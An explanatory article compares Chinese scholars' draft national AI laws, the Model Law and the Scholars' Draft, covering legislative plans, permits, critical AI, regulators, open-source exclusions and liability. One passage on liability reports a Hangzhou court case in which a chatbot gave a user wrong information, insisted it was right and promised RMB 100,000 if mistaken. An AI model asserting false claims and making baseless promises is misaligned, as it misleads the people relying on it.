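# The Chinese legal scholars who drafted proposals for a national AI law

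## Who wrote the drafts, and where China's AI law stands

China regulates artificial intelligence through separate rules for particular technologies and has no single national AI law. In June 2023 the State Council, the country's cabinet, put an AI law on its list of possible future bills, and two groups of Chinese legal scholars soon published complete drafts of their own. Zhou Hui of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS), a state research academy, led the group that wrote the Model Artificial Intelligence Law, or Model Law, which has appeared in four versions since August 2023. Zhang Linghan of China University of Political Science and Law was a leading author of the Artificial Intelligence Law of the People's Republic of China (Draft for Suggestions from Scholars), or Scholars' Draft, published in March 2024. Both drafts are set out in numbered articles like a statute but have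 no legal force. Another scholarly proposal, from Zhejiang University, came out in October 2026, according to Caixin's *中国将加快推进人工智能基础性综合性立法* (2026). By early December 2026 the government had not published its own draft.

An AI law would add to a large body of existing law. Zhi Zhenfeng, a legal researcher at CASS, described its layers to a reporter in July 2026 for Legal Daily's *把鼓励创新支持发展摆在突出位置*. The Civil Code and the Criminal Law provide the general framework. More specific statutes cover cybersecurity, data security and personal information, and the Cybersecurity Law now includes provisions on AI. Ministries have added narrower rules on recommendation algorithms, synthetic media and generative AI.

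### What an expert draft is

An expert draft is a full bill that scholars write without official status and offer to the people who will write the official one. Some of these texts feed directly into legislative work, and their influence is visible in the bill that the legislature later publishes for comment. Others lead nowhere. Webster and Zhou, in *Analyzing an Expert Proposal for China’s Artificial Intelligence Law*, a forum from August 2023, give the example of China's privacy statute, the Personal Information Protection Law. A government office asked a team of scholars to work on the subject, and the team finished a draft in 2005. The official effort then stalled for years. When officials took it up again in the late 2010s, technology and law had changed so much that the 2005 text no longer fitted, and little of it survives in the law that took effect in 2021. (The Zhou of that forum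 is Jason Zhou of Concordia AI, the organisation that led the English translation of the first Model Law, and not Zhou Hui.)

The privacy precedent is uncomfortable for anyone drafting an AI law, since the technology has changed a lot since 2023. Zhou Hui's group seems to have expected this. In its explanatory note to version 1.0, the group described the text as a reference for legislative work and promised a version 2.0.

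When the Scholars' Draft came out, Global Times reported that scholars usually supply two or three drafts before an important law passes. A rival draft is therefore no sign that the government had rejected the first.

### Zhou Hui and the Model Law team

In August 2023 Zhou Hui was deputy director of the Cyber and Information Law Research Office at CASS and chaired a research project on AI ethics and regulation. The Model Law grew out of similar research. DigiChina's English translation, *Artificial Intelligence Law, Model Law v. 1.0 (Expert Suggestion Draft)* (2023), credits the text to a CASS research group that was investigating the state of AI ethics review in China.

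Version 1.0 appeared in August 2023, about two months after the State Council listed an AI law among its future bills. Version 1.1 followed on 7 September. According to the law firm Akin's notice *Artificial Intelligence Model Law 1.1* (2023), the revised draft addressed safety and how to distribute responsibilities and obligations as AI developed quickly.

The group had grown by 16 April 2024, when it presented version 2.0. MLex's *Chinese experts suggest negative list system be included in proposed AI law* (2024) reported that 20 academies and universities and one company were behind the text. It also noted that the drafters included government advisers on AI legislation, so some of those writing the unofficial law had access to the officials preparing the real one. CASS and the Internet Society of China hosted the launch with Tsinghua, Tongji, Shanghai Jiao Tong and other universities.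 Version 2.0 mainly added provisions on open-source AI and intellectual property, including the handling of training data and the protection of AI-generated output. Global Times' *China issues upgraded AI model law, eyeing open source and IP protection* (2024) linked the intellectual property rules to new demand from businesses as AI spread through the economy. The group also planned English, French and Spanish translations, partly to learn from other countries' experience.

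Version 3.0 is harder to date. *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.3.0*, the multilingual edition by Zhou, Cao and colleagues, gives 28 June 2025 as its date of issue. The Chinese text must have existed by then, but the edition's web page gives no separate date for the Chinese text's first release. The page also wrongly calls version 3.0 the "second iteration" of the Model Law. The phrase looks like a leftover from the web page for *The Model Artificial Intelligence Law (MAIL) v.2.0* (2024), where it was correct if one leaves out the minor revision 1.1. The 2025 page names 30 creators, with Zhou Hui first. It highlights features including a "safe harbor" that limits liability for generative AI, protection for whistleblowers, and a procedure for checking whether new and existing legal instruments suit a changing technology.

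### Zhang Linghan and the Scholars' Draft

Zhang Linghan was a professor at China University of Political Science and Law when the Scholars' Draft came out, and was also one of two Chinese experts on the United Nations High-Level Advisory Body on Artificial Intelligence.

The drafting group was much smaller than Zhou Hui's. Besides Zhang, Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence Law of the People’s Republic of China*, list six authors, each from a different institution:

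- Yang Jianjun, professor at Northwest University of Political Science and Law
- Cheng Ying, senior engineer at the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology
- Zhao Jingwu, associate professor at Beihang University
- Han Xuzhi, associate professor at East China University of Political Science and Law
- Zheng Zhifeng, professor at Southwest University of Political Science and Law
- Xu Xiaoben, associate professor at Zhongnan University of Economics and Law

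These are the posts they held in spring 2024. Cheng was the only one of the seven with the title of engineer and the only one who did not work at a university. All seven had taken part in legislative work before, according to Global Times.

The group presented its text in Beijing on 16 March 2024, and an institute at Han's university posted it on the messaging service WeChat the same day. The European Parliament had voted to adopt the EU's AI Act a few days earlier, and the group discussed its own text in relation to that law. Cheng described the European approach as comprehensive and strict government regulation that departs from industrial practice, and the Scholars' Draft as a Chinese alternative that places extra duties only on a limited class of "critical AI". Zhang said that the draft offered directions for China's future legislation. A note in the English translation calls the text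 "a preliminary draft of China's proposed AI Law" and says that it had circulated among legal scholars. A hurried reader could easily take the quoted phrase to mean a government bill.

### What a legislative plan commits the government to

Two bodies decide whether an AI bill advances. The State Council drafts many of China's laws, usually by assigning each bill to a ministry. The Standing Committee of the National People's Congress, the national legislature's permanent body, reviews and passes most laws between the annual sessions of the full Congress. Each body publishes a legislative plan every year. The Standing Committee also adopts a plan for its five-year term, which the Communist Party's central leadership must approve. NPC Observer (2023) explained that this plan sorts projects into three groups by priority or readiness.

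The yearly plans sort bills in a similar way, and a bill's place in them matters more than its inclusion. The State Council has a first list of bills it intends to submit to the Standing Committee, with the ministry responsible for each, and a reserve list of bills it is only preparing to submit. The Standing Committee has three tiers: bills already under review, bills due for a first review, and preparatory projects.

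Even the first list is a statement of intent. Of the sixteen bills the State Council intended to submit in 2025, seven were still waiting for their first review when the Standing Committee drew up its plan for 2026, including a Financial Law and a revision of the Road Traffic Safety Law. Bills can stay on the reserve list much longer. A telecommunications law was on it in 2023, 2025 and 2026.

An AI bill could still be introduced without ever being listed in the plans. Both contain an open clause for legislation that the leadership decides it wants during the year, and in 2026 both clauses mention "new productive forces", the official term for growth driven by advanced technology.

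### The official record, 2023 to 2026

The State Council released its 2023 legislative plan on 6 June 2023. Two days later, Global Times' *Draft AI law to be reviewed by China's top legislature* (2023) reported that a draft AI law "will be submitted" to the Standing Committee that year. The official wording was weaker. The plan's annex of bills, *《国务院2023年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2023), puts the AI law on the reserve list, under the words 预备提请 ("prepare to submit"), rather than among the seventeen bills that the cabinet intended to submit.

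Akin's *China's Legislative Plan for AI Law* (2024) told clients that the State Council "will submit" the draft in 2024. Press coverage had used the same words to overstate the 2023 plan, so Akin's summary is weak evidence of a firm commitment. In any case, the Standing Committee did not take up an AI bill. Its 2026 plan names every bill then under review, and none is an AI law.

In 2025 the State Council dropped the AI law from its lists. *《国务院2025年度立法工作计划》明确的立法项目及负责起草的单位* (2025) includes it neither among the sixteen bills for submission nor among the reserves.

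The subject returned in different words in March 2026, when Zhao Leji, the chairman of the Standing Committee, told the annual session of the Congress that the legislature would step up research on AI-related legislation, according to MLex's *China's top legislature flags AI law research* (2026). Both yearly plans followed on 11 May. The State Council undertook to "加快推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法" (speed up comprehensive legislation for the healthy development of AI). The verb is stronger than any used in 2023, but the sentence is in the plan's introduction. China IP Law Update's *China State Council’s 2026 Legislative Work Plan* (2026), which translates the lists in full, shows no AI law among the fourteen bills for submission or on the reserve list, so no ministry is publicly responsible for drafting one.

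The NPC Standing Committee was more reserved. Its *全国人大常委会2026年度立法工作计划* (2026) mentions AI only in the third tier, in a sentence that also covers taxation, support for agriculture and online abuse. The "relevant parties" are to press on with research and drafting, and the committee will arrange a review 视情, "as circumstances allow". Other entries in that tier name future statutes, such as a Telecommunications Law, but the AI entry gives only a topic, "the healthy development of AI". Neither plan contains the words "Artificial Intelligence Law", so the form of the legislation remains somewhat open.

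Officials continued to discuss the legislation through the rest of the year. At a briefing on government legislation, Wu Zeng, a vice-minister of justice, repeated the State Council's goal but added the word "researching". According to Huanqiu's *我国将加快研究推进人工智能健康发展综合性立法、低空经济立法等*, he said the government would speed up researching and advancing the legislation. On 31 July the National Development and Reform Commission, the planning ministry, held a press conference. ITHome's *国家发改委：将加快《人工智能法》立法进程* (2026) reported in its headline that the ministry would speed up the "Artificial Intelligence Law". But the remarks it reports from the ministry's spokesman, Jiang Yi, are about monitoring AI risks and cushioning the effects on jobs. They do not mention a law, so the headline is weak evidence of a change in policy.

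A statement of 3 November carries more weight, because Caixin's report names the official and gives the substance of the remarks. Wang Ruomeng, a deputy head of the planning ministry's department for innovation and high technology, promised to speed up "basic and comprehensive legislation" (基础性综合性立法), which would supply the main framework of an AI legal system. Wang also promised separate legislation on data, computing power and algorithms and on important uses of AI. The ministry apparently wants both a framework law and narrower rules, but Wang gave no date for either.

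The Standing Committee was in session that week. Legal Daily's *决定十四届全国人大常委会第二十五次会议11月2日至6日在京举行* (2026) had set out the agenda in October. It covered finance, criminal procedure and Antarctica, among other subjects, but included no AI bill. The only AI item was an agreement to establish a World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, which lawmakers ratified on 6 November, according to Xinhua's *China passes law against cross-border corruption* (2026). Ratification commits China to an international body but does not create a domestic AI law. No official draft of such a law had appeared by early December.

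### The terms the drafters use

Both groups of drafters assign duties by role. A *developer* builds an AI system, a *provider* offers it to others and a *user* uses it. For example, a laboratory that trains a language model is the developer, a software firm that turns the model into a medical advice service is the provider, and a clinic that subscribes to the service is the user. One company can hold two of these roles at once.

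The division between developers and providers affects what each must do. Qiheng Chen, a contributor to the forum by Webster and Zhou, pointed out that China's 2023 rules on generative AI treat firms that make models and firms that sell services built on them alike, as "service providers". Model Law 1.0 puts most duties on the provider but requires the developer to help, for instance by explaining how an algorithm works, and the developer cannot use contract terms or claims of business secrecy to avoid this duty. Similarly, Article 33 of the Scholars' Draft requires the provider to tell users about a product's functions, limits and risks, and the developer to cooperate.

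A *foundation model* is a large model, trained on a great deal of data, that others can adapt to many uses. Model Law 1.0 imposes special duties on developers of foundation models without defining the term. The Scholars' Draft lists foundation models in Article 17 among the things the state should support, alongside 通用人工智能. Translators often render the Chinese term as "artificial general intelligence", which suggests a machine that resembles the human mind. The Scholars' Draft defines it in Article 94 by broad cognitive capabilities and multiple applications, and the translator of Zhang and colleagues therefore prefers "general AI" in a note.

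The last term is the hardest to translate into English. The Chinese word *anquan* (安全) means both "safety", as in a system that does not malfunction or hurt anyone, and "security", as in protection against attackers or threats to the state, so translators have to choose each time. In the English version of the Scholars' Draft, the state assures the "safety" of AI in Article 4, while developers, providers and users must protect AI "security" in Article 8. The Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places. A duty of *anquan* can therefore cover anything from a faulty medical model to a leak of sensitive data, and the English word alone does not show how much the duty covers.

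## Which AI systems need approval, and what safety duties follow

The two drafts differ most on when the state should step in. Model Law 1.0 requires a government permit before anyone develops or offers an AI product on a published negative list. For all other AI products, the provider only has to file, or register information with the regulator. The Scholars' Draft creates no permit of its own. It places extra duties on critical AI, and the authorities decide which systems count as critical. In *Artificial Intelligence “Law(s)” in China*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues call the Model Law centralised and precautionary and the Scholars' Draft flexible and tiered. All five helped write Model Law 3.0, yet they say the Scholars' Draft places a lighter burden on companies in the early stages of development.

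### The negative list in Model Law 1.0

Article 24 allows a company to develop and offer items on the negative list once it has a permit, so the list does not ban anything by itself. Johanna Costigan, a contributor to the forum by Webster and Zhou, nevertheless described the listed items as "off-limits". Only foreign actors face something like a blacklist. Under Article 59, the regulator can add foreign organisations or individuals to the list if their AI activities harm Chinese citizens' rights, national security or the public interest, and can then restrict or prohibit their AI work in China.

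Article 23, in the translation on DigiChina, leaves the contents of the list to the national AI regulator, which must update it periodically. The regulator must consider how important the AI is to the economy and society, and how much harm would follow if someone attacked, tampered with, destroyed, or illegally obtained or used it. This harm test covers only things that people do to the system, so a model that fails by itself, or behaves in ways its developer did not intend, fits the wording badly. The regulator could still list such a model because of its importance. Article 61 of the Scholars' Draft sorts AI by similar considerations, but without the condition about attack or misuse.

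The permit covers research and development as well as sale, so a company needs it before work begins. Article 25 of Model Law 1.0 limits applicants to legal entities established in China whose main person in charge is a Chinese citizen. Applicants need specialist staff for quality, safety, human supervision and compliance, along with systems for data security and ethics review, an emergency plan, and suitable premises and funding. Article 26 also requires a security assessment report. A developer that cannot start work without a permit has no system to assess yet, so the report could presumably cover only a plan or an earlier model.

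Each permit has a fixed duration and scope. The holder must apply again if a technical improvement, a new use or a different group of users changes the risks. The regulator can suspend the permit after a major security incident or repeated smaller ones. Among other duties, Article 50 of Model Law 1.0 requires providers of listed AI to ensure that people can intervene and take over at any time while a system runs autonomously. The parallel article for developers of listed AI covers documents, quality management and safety evaluation, but not human takeover.

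A provider whose AI is not on the list can launch it first and file within ten working days. The filing includes the types of algorithm, the area of use and the provider's own safety assessment, and the regulator has 30 working days to issue a filing number. Model Law 1.0 requires all developers and providers, whether or not their AI is on the list, to test their systems before release and repair any security defects they find. Providers must also keep risk records for three years and audit their products at least every two years.

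Article 43 applies to everyone who develops a foundation model, whether or not the model is on the list. These developers must manage security risks, control their models and data, set rules for companies that build on the model, and cut off any that seriously break the law. They must also publish a yearly social responsibility report and set up an independent body, made up mainly of outsiders, to supervise development. This body looks weak as drafted, because the developer sets it up and Article 43 gives it no power to stop a training run or block a release. Jason Zhou, in Webster and Zhou's forum, saw the foundation-model and human-control provisions as evidence that Chinese and foreign experts' views on the risks of advanced AI were partly converging.

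### What versions 2.0 and 3.0 changed

Zhou Hui explained the design of version 2.0 in Yang, Zhang, Zhou and colleagues' *人工智能法* (2024), a Beihang University journal symposium that included drafters of both texts. Listed AI still needs a permit for both development and provision. Providers of unlisted AI have to file only when their service reaches a certain number of users. Pure research and development needs no filing, as in version 1.0, which required only providers to file. The change is therefore the user threshold, which mostly helps small companies and new products.

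Zhou Hui also explained why the group preferred a list to a system of risk grades. AI changes quickly, and vague grading standards would leave companies unsure of their obligations and raise compliance costs. A company can check whether its product is on a list, though how certain it can be depends on how precisely the regulator writes the entries.

According to Zhou Hui's contribution to the Beihang symposium, version 2.0 could also reduce personal-information duties while foundation models are being developed and create special zones where cities have more freedom to govern AI. Companies that invest in AI safety could receive tax credits. Wang and colleagues also point to its new duties for state bodies and platform operators.

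Version 3.0 keeps the negative list, and its main addition to the safety rules is ethics review throughout a system's life cycle. Zhou and colleagues also describe regulators with their own technical capacity, and third-party evaluation as support for smaller companies. The group released Version 3.0 on 29 March 2025, according to Legal Daily, three months before the date on the multilingual edition.

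### Critical AI and general-purpose AI in the Scholars' Draft

Under Article 49 of the Scholars' Draft, developers and providers need a licence only where another law or administrative regulation requires one. Self-driving vehicles would still need approval for road tests and market entry, and anyone who uses AI in medical services would have to hold the usual medical qualifications.

Article 50 defines critical AI. Zhang and colleagues include four kinds:

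- AI used in critical information infrastructure, the networks and systems on which essential services depend
- AI with a significant impact on personal rights such as life, freedom and dignity
- foundation models that reach a certain level of computing power, parameters and scale of use (parameters are the adjustable numbers that a model learns in training)
- other cases that laws and administrative regulations specify

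Developers and providers of critical AI must set up a specialised security management body, name a person responsible for protection and publish that person's contact details. They must assess security risks every year, fix what they find and report to the authorities. They must also tell users about risks, prepare an emergency plan and report a merger or dissolution. The authorities also carry out regular assessments and random inspections under Article 62.

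Zhang and colleagues ask for less human control than Model Law 1.0 does. Article 55 of their draft requires suitable means for users to supervise a critical system, and Article 56 allows developers and providers to interrupt its operation in an emergency. Neither article guarantees that a person can take over at any time.

The timing is also a problem. Article 51 requires companies to plan, build and use security measures in step with the critical system, so a developer must know at the planning stage that the system will count as critical. But the duty to register begins when the provider receives a notice of determination. Critical status may be easy to predict for power grids or hospitals, but for a foundation model it depends on a threshold that the draft does not give.

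The strongest provision for advanced models is outside the chapter on critical AI. Article 77 requires developers of general-purpose AI to ensure that it is safe and trustworthy through "value alignment and other technical means". Value alignment means making a system's behaviour follow human values and intentions. Developers must also regularly assess the system's safety, based on its risks and capabilities, and report the results to the authorities. Article 94 defines general-purpose AI broadly enough that Article 77 arguably covers today's large language models. The duty applies regardless of compute thresholds or government notice. But the article sets no standard for passing an assessment and no date for the first one, so a developer could apparently release a model before assessing it under this rule.

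### One foundation model under both drafts

Suppose a Chinese company plans to train a large language model, sell it to the public as a chatbot and license it to other firms. The table shows the main steps under Model Law 1.0 and the draft by Zhang and colleagues.

| Stage | Model Law 1.0, on the list | Model Law 1.0, off the list | Scholars' Draft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | Permit: 10 working days for preliminary review, 45 days for a decision, possibly 10 more | No approval | No approval |
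| Before release | Permit for provision; security testing | Security testing | Security risk assessment, by the company or a third party |
| After release | Permit number on the product | Filing within 10 working days; regulator has 30 working days | If critical: registration within 7 working days of the notice; authority has 30 working days; yearly risk assessment |
| After an update | New permit if the risks change | Amended filing within 10 working days if the filed details change | New risk assessment if the change is significant |

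In the Chinese original on DigiChina, the longest wait for a permit would be 55 days, not counting time to correct the application. The 10 working days for preliminary review and the 45-day period both start at 受理, the formal acceptance of an application, so the preliminary review would take place within the 45 days. The English version uses "receiving" for one period and "accepting" for the other, which suggests that they run one after the other and add up to about ten weeks. Either wait seems manageable for a single large project. Repeat applications could be more of a burden, because a company that improves its model every few months might need a new permit each time the risks change.

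In return, the regulator learns about a listed model before training and can refuse it. The Scholars' Draft requires a company to assess a model before release, but the company keeps the report and does not have to submit it. Wang and colleagues slightly overstate the point when they write that compliance obligations begin only after a system is designated as critical AI, since everyone must do this assessment. They are right that development does not require general approval.

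The threshold may delay designation further. Article 50 of the draft by Zhang and colleagues combines computing power and parameters with scale of use. If a model must meet all three measures, the authorities cannot designate it until many people are using it, however capable it is at launch. They also have no deadline for sending the notice. Registration is a record-keeping step, because Article 53 allows the authority to ask for more material but gives it no express power to refuse.

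### One new regulator or several existing ones

Model Law 1.0 puts a new National AI Office in charge of AI development and management and requires other departments to cooperate within their own responsibilities. Its drafters wanted to avoid what Chinese officials and scholars call "nine dragons governing water" (九龙治水), in which several agencies claim authority over the same subject.

In the forum by Webster and Zhou, Mingli Shi doubted that a new office would be enough. China's privacy law had made the Cyberspace Administration, the internet regulator, responsible for coordinating supervision, but authority remained split among market, industry, police and sector regulators. Shi argued that the AI office would need concrete powers to investigate, regulate and enforce, and that the law would also have to limit the powers of existing agencies. Article 51 of Model Law 1.0 partly meets the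 demand for powers by making the regulator responsible for issuing rules and investigating violations, but no article reduces the existing agencies' powers.

Qiheng Chen argued in the same forum that agencies already regulate competition, data privacy and the industries that use AI, so defining the new office's authority requires knowing which harms existing law cannot handle. Zhou Hui said in the Beihang symposium that version 2.0 keeps a single lead regulator, defines its duties more systematically and has it set up an expert committee on AI ethics. These changes strengthen the regulator but do not settle where other agencies' authority ends.

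The Scholars' Draft leaves AI supervision to existing departments, each in its own field (Article 59), and creates a national mechanism to coordinate them (Article 58). This would be easier to set up than a new office, and it suits medical devices and self-driving cars, which already have regulators. General-purpose models are harder to assign to one department. Cheng Ying, one of the drafters, acknowledged this in the Beihang symposium, citing a British white paper's finding that such models cross too many fields for any single regulator, and concluded that the law should leave room for institutional reform. In the draft by Zhang and colleagues, "the State" identifies critical AI, and no article names the department that would designate a foundation model.

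Both drafts could also add to the paperwork companies already face. The Cyberspace Administration requires providers of certain algorithms and generative AI services to register before offering them, and Wang and colleagues count more than 2,500 registrations by August 2024. The lawyer Hunter Dorwart warned in Webster and Zhou's forum that Model Law 1.0's filings and security assessments could overlap with existing ones. Cheng reported the same complaint from companies, which struggled to tell where the evaluation of large models ended and ethics review began, and wanted the law to create a single system of assessment and review. Model Law 1.0 instead requires security evaluation and ethics review "in accordance with relevant national regulations", which leaves the existing procedures in place.

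### The missing list and the missing threshold

Neither draft identifies the foundation models that would face its strictest rules. Shi and Jason Zhou both made this criticism of Model Law 1.0 in Webster and Zhou's forum. Shi said a long or vague list of products subject to these rules could hold back the industry, and Jason Zhou said the balance between innovation and safety would depend on the list's exact contents. Version 2.0 reduced the burden on products that aren't on the list, but Zhou Hui's account of that version doesn't name any product that would be on it.

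Article 73 of Model Law 1.0 requires the regulator to publish the list at least six months before the law takes effect. Later revisions need only "timely" publication, with no minimum notice and no transition rule for projects under way, so a company could be halfway through training when the regulator adds its model to the list.

The Scholars' Draft leaves its compute threshold to standards that the authorities adjust as technology develops. In the Beihang symposium, Zhang Linghan defended this flexibility as a way to avoid uniform rules that would soon be outdated. The argument has some merit. In the same symposium, Cheng cited an American executive order that, by Cheng's account, required disclosure only for models more capable than GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023. A statute with its threshold fixed at that level would now cover many ordinary models. But the draft sets no deadline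 for the first standard, so the law could take effect before any foundation model counts as critical AI.

### The exclusions for research and open-source AI

Article 95 of the Scholars' Draft exempts personal or family use of AI, scientific research, and free and open-source AI from the entire law. It leaves military AI to separate rules from the Central Military Commission. Model Law 1.0 has no comparable list of exclusions.

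Han Xuzhi, another of the drafters, explained the research exclusion in the Beihang symposium. If the law covered pure research, many university laboratories would have to follow its rules on risk assessment and data quality. Han therefore separated development (开发), which aims at a product, from research and development (研发), which includes pure science. The law would cover development if the product eventually reaches third parties or the public. This protects academic work, but leaves it unclear whether the law would cover a company that trains a powerful model and uses it only internally. Model Law 1.0 uses the broader word 研发, so the same company would need a permit if its model were on the list.

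The open-source exclusion raises a larger safety problem. At the Beihang symposium, Zhang Linghan and Han described it using the Chinese word 免费 ("without charge"), which Han applied to the act of providing open-source AI. A company that publishes a model's weights (its learned parameters) for anyone to download for free would apparently be exempt from the law for that release, including the reporting duty in Article 77, even if the model would otherwise be critical AI. If the company also sold access to the model, the paid service would probably remain covered.

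Han argued that the provider of an open model cannot effectively control what others do with it, and that extra duties would damage an ecosystem the industry depends on. This is a good reason not to hold the developer responsible for every later use, but a weaker reason to drop safety assessment before release, the last point at which the developer still controls the model. The draft is also not entirely consistent, because Article 90 separately exempts open-source foundation models from one form of shared liability, which free models would not need if Article 95 already excluded them.

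The exclusion would cover far more than hobby projects. A 2026 Fudan University report lists supplying open-source models as one way China is turning AI into a development tool for more countries. Under Article 95, the most capable of these models could be exempt from the duties that a smaller company would owe for a paid chatbot.

Zhou Hui's group started from the opposite position. In Webster and Zhou's forum, Chen criticised version 1.0 for treating open-source models like any others, even though their developers may be researchers who cannot afford continuing compliance. In response, version 2.0 added separate compliance guidelines and, under certain conditions, reduced liability for providers of AI that is both free and open-source. In the Beihang symposium, Zhou Hui describes these measures as easing the consequences for open-source developers without exempting them from the law. A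 listed open model would therefore presumably still need a permit.

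## Who pays when AI causes harm, and how breaches are punished

Model Law 1.0 and the Scholars' Draft both provide for compensating victims and penalizing companies. Model Law 1.0 covers compensation in a single article, while the Scholars' Draft has separate rules for providers, users, foundation models and insurers. The penalties are similar, although the penalty articles of Model Law 1.0 contain several errors.

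### Fault and presumed fault

Liability for harm usually depends on *fault*, which means the victim must prove that the defendant acted intentionally or carelessly. Under *presumed fault*, the victim proves the harm and its cause, and the defendant must then prove that it was not at fault. Under *strict liability*, the defendant must pay however careful it was. Under *joint liability* (in full, joint and several liability), the victim can collect the whole sum from any one defendant, and the defendants then divide it among themselves.

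Article 66 of Model Law 1.0 applies one rule to all AI. A developer or provider that fails to meet its duties under the law must compensate anyone its AI harms as a result, unless it can prove that it was not at fault. That exception is typical of presumed fault, but the wording seems to require the victim to prove a breach of duty first. The court can base compensation on the victim's loss or the company's gain.

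Under Article 85 of the Scholars' Draft, a provider of ordinary AI must pay for harm if it breached its duties under the law. A provider of critical AI must pay unless it proves that it was not at fault, so the victim does not have to identify a breach. Wang and colleagues describe this stricter rule as applying to developers, but Article 85 names only providers. A company that builds a critical system and leaves another firm to offer it would not be presumed at fault.

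Victims of ordinary AI may do better under the Scholars' Draft than under Model Law 1.0, despite the draft's reputation for being easier on companies. Once victims prove a breach, Article 85 of the draft gives the provider no further defence. Under the Model Law, a provider that missed a safety problem because a supplier hid it could still argue that it was not at fault.

Neither draft helps a victim who cannot show a loss. *AI“承诺”生成内容有误将赔偿* (2026) describes a Hangzhou Internet Court case in which a user named Liang asked a chatbot about applying to a university and received wrong information about one of its campuses. When Liang objected, the chatbot insisted that it was right and promised RMB 100,000 if it was wrong. Liang sued for RMB 9,999. The court held that an AI system has no legal personality and that its promise did not bind the company. The company also argued that Liang had suffered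 no actual loss, and it could argue the same under either draft. Both drafts let prosecutors and consumer organisations sue in the public interest over harm to large numbers of people, which may be more practical than thousands of small claims.

Chinese legal scholars disagree about whether the liability rule should depend on an AI system's risk. *人工智能应用责任的主体识别与归责设计* (2024), an article on liability for applied AI, proposes strict liability for high-risk systems, presumed fault for limited-risk systems and ordinary fault for the rest, mainly so that victims of the most dangerous systems receive adequate compensation. Wu, in *Fault-Based Liability for Artificial Intelligence Torts*, replies that a "high-risk" label cannot justify strict liability by itself, and that a fault rule lets a court examine what each party did. Xu Rongling (2025), in *人工智能侵权立法中的归责逻辑冲突与矫正*, argues that risk tiers confuse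 administrative law, which controls risks to the public, with tort law, which traditionally varies its rules according to which right the defendant infringed.

Xu's objection has some force against Article 85, because a victim's burden of proof would depend on how the authorities classify a system. The best argument for presuming fault is that the provider holds the logs and test results, but this is also true of ordinary AI, so the argument supports a wider presumption than the one in the Scholars' Draft.

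### A hospital follows the wrong advice

Suppose a hospital uses a diagnostic tool that another company provides. The tool gives wrong advice, the hospital follows it, and a patient loses RMB 800,000. The provider has liability insurance for RMB 500,000, and the hospital has no insurance that covers the tool.

The tool is probably critical AI under the Scholars' Draft, because a diagnosis can affect a patient's life. But the draft leaves open whether presumed fault applies before the authorities designate the tool as critical, so the table shows both tiers.

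| Issue | Model Law 1.0 | Scholars' Draft, ordinary AI | Scholars' Draft, critical AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm, and that the tool caused it | Patient proves | Patient proves | Patient proves |
| Provider's breach of the AI law | Patient apparently proves | Patient proves | No proof needed |
| Provider's fault | Provider can disprove | No separate test | Provider must disprove |
| Hospital's fault | Existing law applies | Patient proves | Patient proves |

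Causation could be the hardest thing for the patient to prove, because the illness might have done the same damage anyway and a doctor made the final decision. *人工智能产品责任的立法更新* (2024), an article on AI product liability, recommends a presumption of causation. It also distinguishes AI that assists a person from AI that replaces one, to help courts decide whether the person's own act was the real cause. Neither draft includes these rules.

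Article 72 of the Scholars' Draft, the most important one for the hospital, allows medical staff to use AI output only as a reference. A doctor who follows the tool without independent judgment breaks this rule, and the patient can use that breach as strong evidence of the hospital's fault under Article 86, which covers users. If the doctor examined the patient and had good reasons to agree with the tool, the hospital has a much better defence. The provider could also cite Article 72 to argue that the tool was only a reference and that the doctor's decision caused the harm.

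The draft places few other duties on professional users. Liu and Ma (2025), in *生成式人工智能使用者注意义务的规范来源*, argue that professionals whose use of AI carries high risks should manage those risks, check the quality of the data they enter and keep the system up to date. Such rules would give a court more guidance than Article 72 alone.

Articles 85 and 86 also overlap. Article 85 applies where AI "products and services" cause damage, and Article 86 where their "use" does. A wrong diagnosis by an AI system fits both. Under Article 86 the provider pays only if it breached its duties, so the provider of a critical system would argue that Article 86 applies, to avoid being presumed at fault. The legislature would need to state which article prevails.

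### Who owes the remaining RMB 300,000

Article 91 of the Scholars' Draft lets the patient claim directly from the insurer, and whoever is liable for the harm must cover any shortfall. If only the provider is liable, the insurer pays RMB 500,000 and the provider owes the remaining RMB 300,000.

If the hospital is also at fault, the result depends on how the court divides the loss. Under Article 86, the provider bears "corresponding" liability, which suggests liability for a share of the loss rather than joint liability for all of it. In the table, the policy is assumed to cover only the provider's own share.

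| Court's finding | Insurer pays | Provider pays | Hospital pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Provider alone liable | RMB 500,000 | RMB 300,000 | Nothing |
| Provider 75%, hospital 25% | RMB 500,000 | RMB 100,000 | RMB 200,000 |
| Equal shares | RMB 400,000 | Nothing | RMB 400,000 |
| Hospital alone liable | Nothing | Nothing | RMB 800,000 |

Article 91 as worded might support a claim for the full RMB 500,000 even in the last two cases, because it requires only that the AI caused damage and that the provider or user had insured it. The hospital would then owe RMB 300,000 in both cases. An insurer that had agreed to cover the provider's liability would presumably contest such a claim.

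Model Law 1.0 has no article on insurance. If the patient wins against the provider alone, the provider owes the full RMB 800,000, recovers RMB 500,000 from its insurer and pays the remaining RMB 300,000 itself.

The Scholars' Draft encourages insurance without making it compulsory. Insurers could inspect a company's safety measures, recommend improvements, and raise the premium or end the contract if the company neglects its duties. This gives companies a financial reason to be careful. But insurers could stop covering the riskiest systems, and a patient harmed by a small uninsured provider might collect little.

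Two other articles could change who pays and how much. Under Article 88, a provider or hospital that has compensated the patient can recover the money from the producer and seller of a defective product. The patient can also claim directly from them. Both claims require the diagnostic tool to count as a product rather than a service, but the draft does not define the distinction. Article 89 adds a sum beyond the victim's loss, known as punitive damages, if the party at fault knew of a significant safety risk and failed to act, and the circumstances are serious. A provider that ignored earlier reports of the same wrong diagnosis might have to pay punitive damages. The article sets no amount or upper limit.

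### Foundation models and the open-source exception

If the diagnostic tool runs on a third company's foundation model, Article 90 of the Scholars' Draft places liability mainly on those who build, offer or use the derived system. The foundation model's provider is jointly liable only if it knew, or should have known, that they were using the model for illegal activities and failed to take the necessary measures. The provider would therefore probably not be liable for an honest mistake in a diagnosis.

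Providers of open-source foundation models are exempt from this joint liability, even if they know about the illegal use. Han Xuzhi's argument that providers cannot control what others do with open models applies here too. In *Open Source AI, Open Liability AI*, Choi rejects special treatment for open-source AI and compares it to charitable immunity, a discredited doctrine that protected charities from liability for harm they caused. Choi argues that giving something away does not entitle the giver to harm others.

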